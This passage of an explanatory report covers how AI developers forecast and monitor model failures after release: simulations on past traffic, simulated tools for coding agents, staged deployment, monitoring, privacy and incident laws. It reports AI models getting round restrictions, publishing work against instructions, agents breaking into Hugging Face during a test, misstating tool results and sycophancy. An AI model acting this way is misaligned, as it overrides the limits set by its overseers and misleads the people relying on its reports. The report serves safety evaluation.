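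This is encouraging, since a developer can repair software more easily than predict what users will ask. But the prompts changed little here partly because each model replaced a similar one after a few months. Old traffic contains only the requests that people thought worth sending to the old model. Suppose a new model can edit video, and video editing makes up 5% of its traffic. If the model fails on 1% of those requests and 0.1% of all others, a simulation based on old traffic forecasts a failure rate of 0.1%, while the live rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.145%. A larger sample of old conversations would not correct the forecast. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle sudden changes in what a model can do. For new abilities, a developer still has to write tests in advance and watch the first users closely.

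Rates also change while the model stays the same, perhaps partly because of updates to the system prompt. The researchers found that, at the median, rates varied more from week to week within the earlier releases than from one release to the next. The changes between releases were larger only among the categories that varied most.

A developer who compares one week of the old model with one week of the new may therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model. Which weeks the prefixes come from also matters. The researchers drew them from a long period to even out seasonal differences, but they now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

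### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't see ChatGPT's recent conversations, so they need a public substitute such as WildChat to forecast failures. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in live ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

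That is a good result, given that the conversations were two to three years older than the traffic they stood in for. In a companion analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat prompts about as often as it had in ChatGPT. OpenAI knew of this behavior only in GPT-5.1 and later models, so old conversations can reveal some new faults in a new model.

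The forecasts were far worse for six categories of dishonesty that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as promising to continue a task in the background or misstating what a tool returned. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the other categories. But they also give an average error of 3.6 for all eight dishonesty categories, which include these six, so the two figures can't be averages of the same measure. A separate statistical score was also significantly worse for the six, so the difference is credible even if its size is doubtful. WildChat's chats are mostly short and contain very little of the tool use in which such failures arise.

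Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in the dishonesty categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer reads the same whether or not the reasoning expressed doubt.

### Simulating the tools of coding agents

An agent that repairs software may use tools hundreds of times in one session to read files, run programs or fetch data. The results depend on the state of the world outside the conversation, which has usually changed by the time of the simulation. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could also cause the damage the simulation is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses.

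They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4, and had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the final turn. The model that played the tools, another copy of GPT-5.4, had four aids:

- the original session, so that if both agents ran the same command, they got the same response
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed nothing from outside
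- a database of tool responses from other sessions, as examples of what each tool's output looks like
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

The researchers then gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the real and simulated versions of each session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

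The researchers had refined both the simulation and the judge over eight rounds, so the judge was not weak. But it used the same model as the simulated tools and might have missed flaws that a more capable agent would notice.

A realistic session also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which is good evidence that the invented responses did not distort its behaviour much. Forecasting a new model is harder. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the researchers published no comparison with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour. The original session also helps less as the new agent departs from the old one's path, so the simulation is probably least reliable for the models that have changed most. Because all the sessions came from OpenAI staff, the results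 may not apply to customers, whose projects and habits differ.

### Copied traffic and gradual release

Software engineers have long used other methods to try new systems on real traffic, and developers also apply them to AI models. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes shadow deployment as usually the first of these methods. The developer sends a copy of each live message to the new model, but users receive only the current model's reply. This bases the forecast on current inputs, but users never react to the new model's replies. A shadow agent also can't be allowed to act, because it would repeat the current agent's actions, such as booking a flight.

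In a canary deployment, the developer gives the new model a small share of the traffic and increases it if the early results are good. ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would occur 1,800 times a week, and a new model that handled 1% of the traffic would produce about 18 such failures in its first week. If monitoring caught one in ten, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. A simulation of a million messages would probably contain no such failure.

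About 18 users still encounter the failure before the developer has had a week to look for it. A canary release reduces the harm but does not prevent it, which may be unacceptable for the most severe failures. Results from a small group can also mislead the developer. Volunteers for early access probably use the product differently from everyone else, and even randomly chosen users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do and start giving it harder tasks.

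If the trial goes badly, the developer needs to return quickly to the previous version. A blue-green deployment allows this by keeping two identical set-ups, one serving users while engineers update the other.

*Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) sets out similar stages for systems that run agents. Engineers first test on a few chips, then record the demands real agents place on the system and use the recordings to prepare it. After release, they use live traffic as the benchmark, because no recording fully matches it.

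OpenAI releases its most capable models in stages for safety reasons too. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model starts in isolated research environments, then goes to employees who use it for practical work, and only then to customers. It needs a safety review before each move. The company tightened these rules after its agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. It concluded that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models, and it now monitors all internal use of its frontier models that involves tools.

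### A long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that the company's test suite had missed. OpenAI discovered them by giving a limited number of people inside the company access to a general-purpose model that could work by itself for very long periods, and monitoring what the model did.

Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction and reported back to the user. The newer model often kept trying, and sometimes it found a way around the restriction. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but together led to a result nobody would have approved. Tests written for shorter tasks were unlikely to reveal this behavior because they ended before persistence could make a difference.

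OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It found that the model became worse at remembering its instructions over long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session until the user has checked it. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored access for limited internal use and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

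This is good evidence that a small, monitored release can find failures that tests miss, but the evidence that the repairs worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no counts, and the engineers who designed the monitor already knew what the replayed failures looked like. The company also acknowledges that a replayed model does not always attempt the same actions. A few weeks without incident among a limited number of users can't rule out rarer failures.

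Even with so few users, some effects spread before OpenAI could stop them. In one case, the model went against its instructions and published its work, a useful technique for training a small language model, outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other people had already seen it and went on to use it in their own work. If the model had published someone's private data instead, withdrawing it would have come too late to keep it private.

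### What monitoring can find

A monitor that searches live traffic for known kinds of failure will miss the kinds that nobody has listed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes having a reasoning model infer from users' reactions, such as "you never sent that email", whether the chatbot did something wrong and what it was. This can reveal failures that no test author imagined, but only if users notice and mention them. The sycophantic GPT-4o update pleased many of the people it flattered, and most failures among WildChat's least skilled users left no visible sign.

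Another approach is to compare a model's responses over time. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes recording the distribution of a model's responses to given conditions, and measuring the distance between the latest distribution and either the previous one or the original. Comparing only with the previous distribution can miss gradual change. Suppose an alarm sounds when the share of refusals changes by two percentage points, and the share rises by one point every month. Comparing each month with the one before will never trigger the alarm, but comparing with the first month will trigger it after two months.

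Safeguards make some failures harder to study. If a filter stops an agent before it deletes a file, the developer can't tell whether the agent would have gone through with it. OpenAI lists this among the limits of its monitoring. It adds that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that its researchers' work poorly represents how other people use the models. To find failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, the company has other AI agents change tasks and environments until a model misbehaves.

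### Monitoring without reading people's conversations

Users' conversations contain medical, financial and personal secrets, so a developer needs ways to count failures without staff reading the messages. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A program removed account details and identifying information, another model graded the replies, and the researchers published only totals.

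These protections have gaps. A conversation with no names in it may still identify someone by describing a rare illness in a small town. Publishing only totals for large groups, as the ChatGPT usage study did with people's occupations, protects individuals better. But a rule that hides every group of fewer than 100 people would also hide a failure that affected only 30.

Privacy choices also affect which failures a developer can count. Besides conversations with attachments, the researchers left out people who had opted out, business customers and Temporary Chats, which people may choose for the subjects they least want on record. Suppose the excluded conversations make up 20% of traffic and fail 60 times in 100,000 replies, while the rest fail 20 times. The true rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 in 100,000, but the developer measures 20. If people move their most sensitive questions into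 excluded conversations, the measured rate may drop while the true rate stays the same.

### What outsiders can check

The company that measures these rates is usually also the one that sells the model. Publishing forecasts before release and results afterwards, as Williams and colleagues recommend, makes it harder to hide an unexpectedly bad result, but outsiders still have to trust the company's sampling, its grader and its choice of categories. For example, the error in the rate of made-up facts made the simulation look better than it was. The researchers found and disclosed the error themselves, and nobody outside OpenAI could easily have found it, because the correct figure came from private traffic.

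On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors can use unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what they need. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

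thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The first assessments also concentrate on training and on internal use, so they will not independently check failure rates among ChatGPT's users. For that, outsiders still depend on WildChat and similar collections.

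### Legal duties after release

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Such incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, companies that supply AI for purposes such as recruitment will also have to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime.

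A California law signed in September 2025 requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an authority within 24 hours.

Neither law sets a maximum failure rate for chatbots or requires developers to forecast failure rates. The rise in made-up facts from 268 to 322 per 100,000 replies would not by itself count as an incident under either law. California's definition of an incident covers one kind of failure even if no one has been hurt, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.
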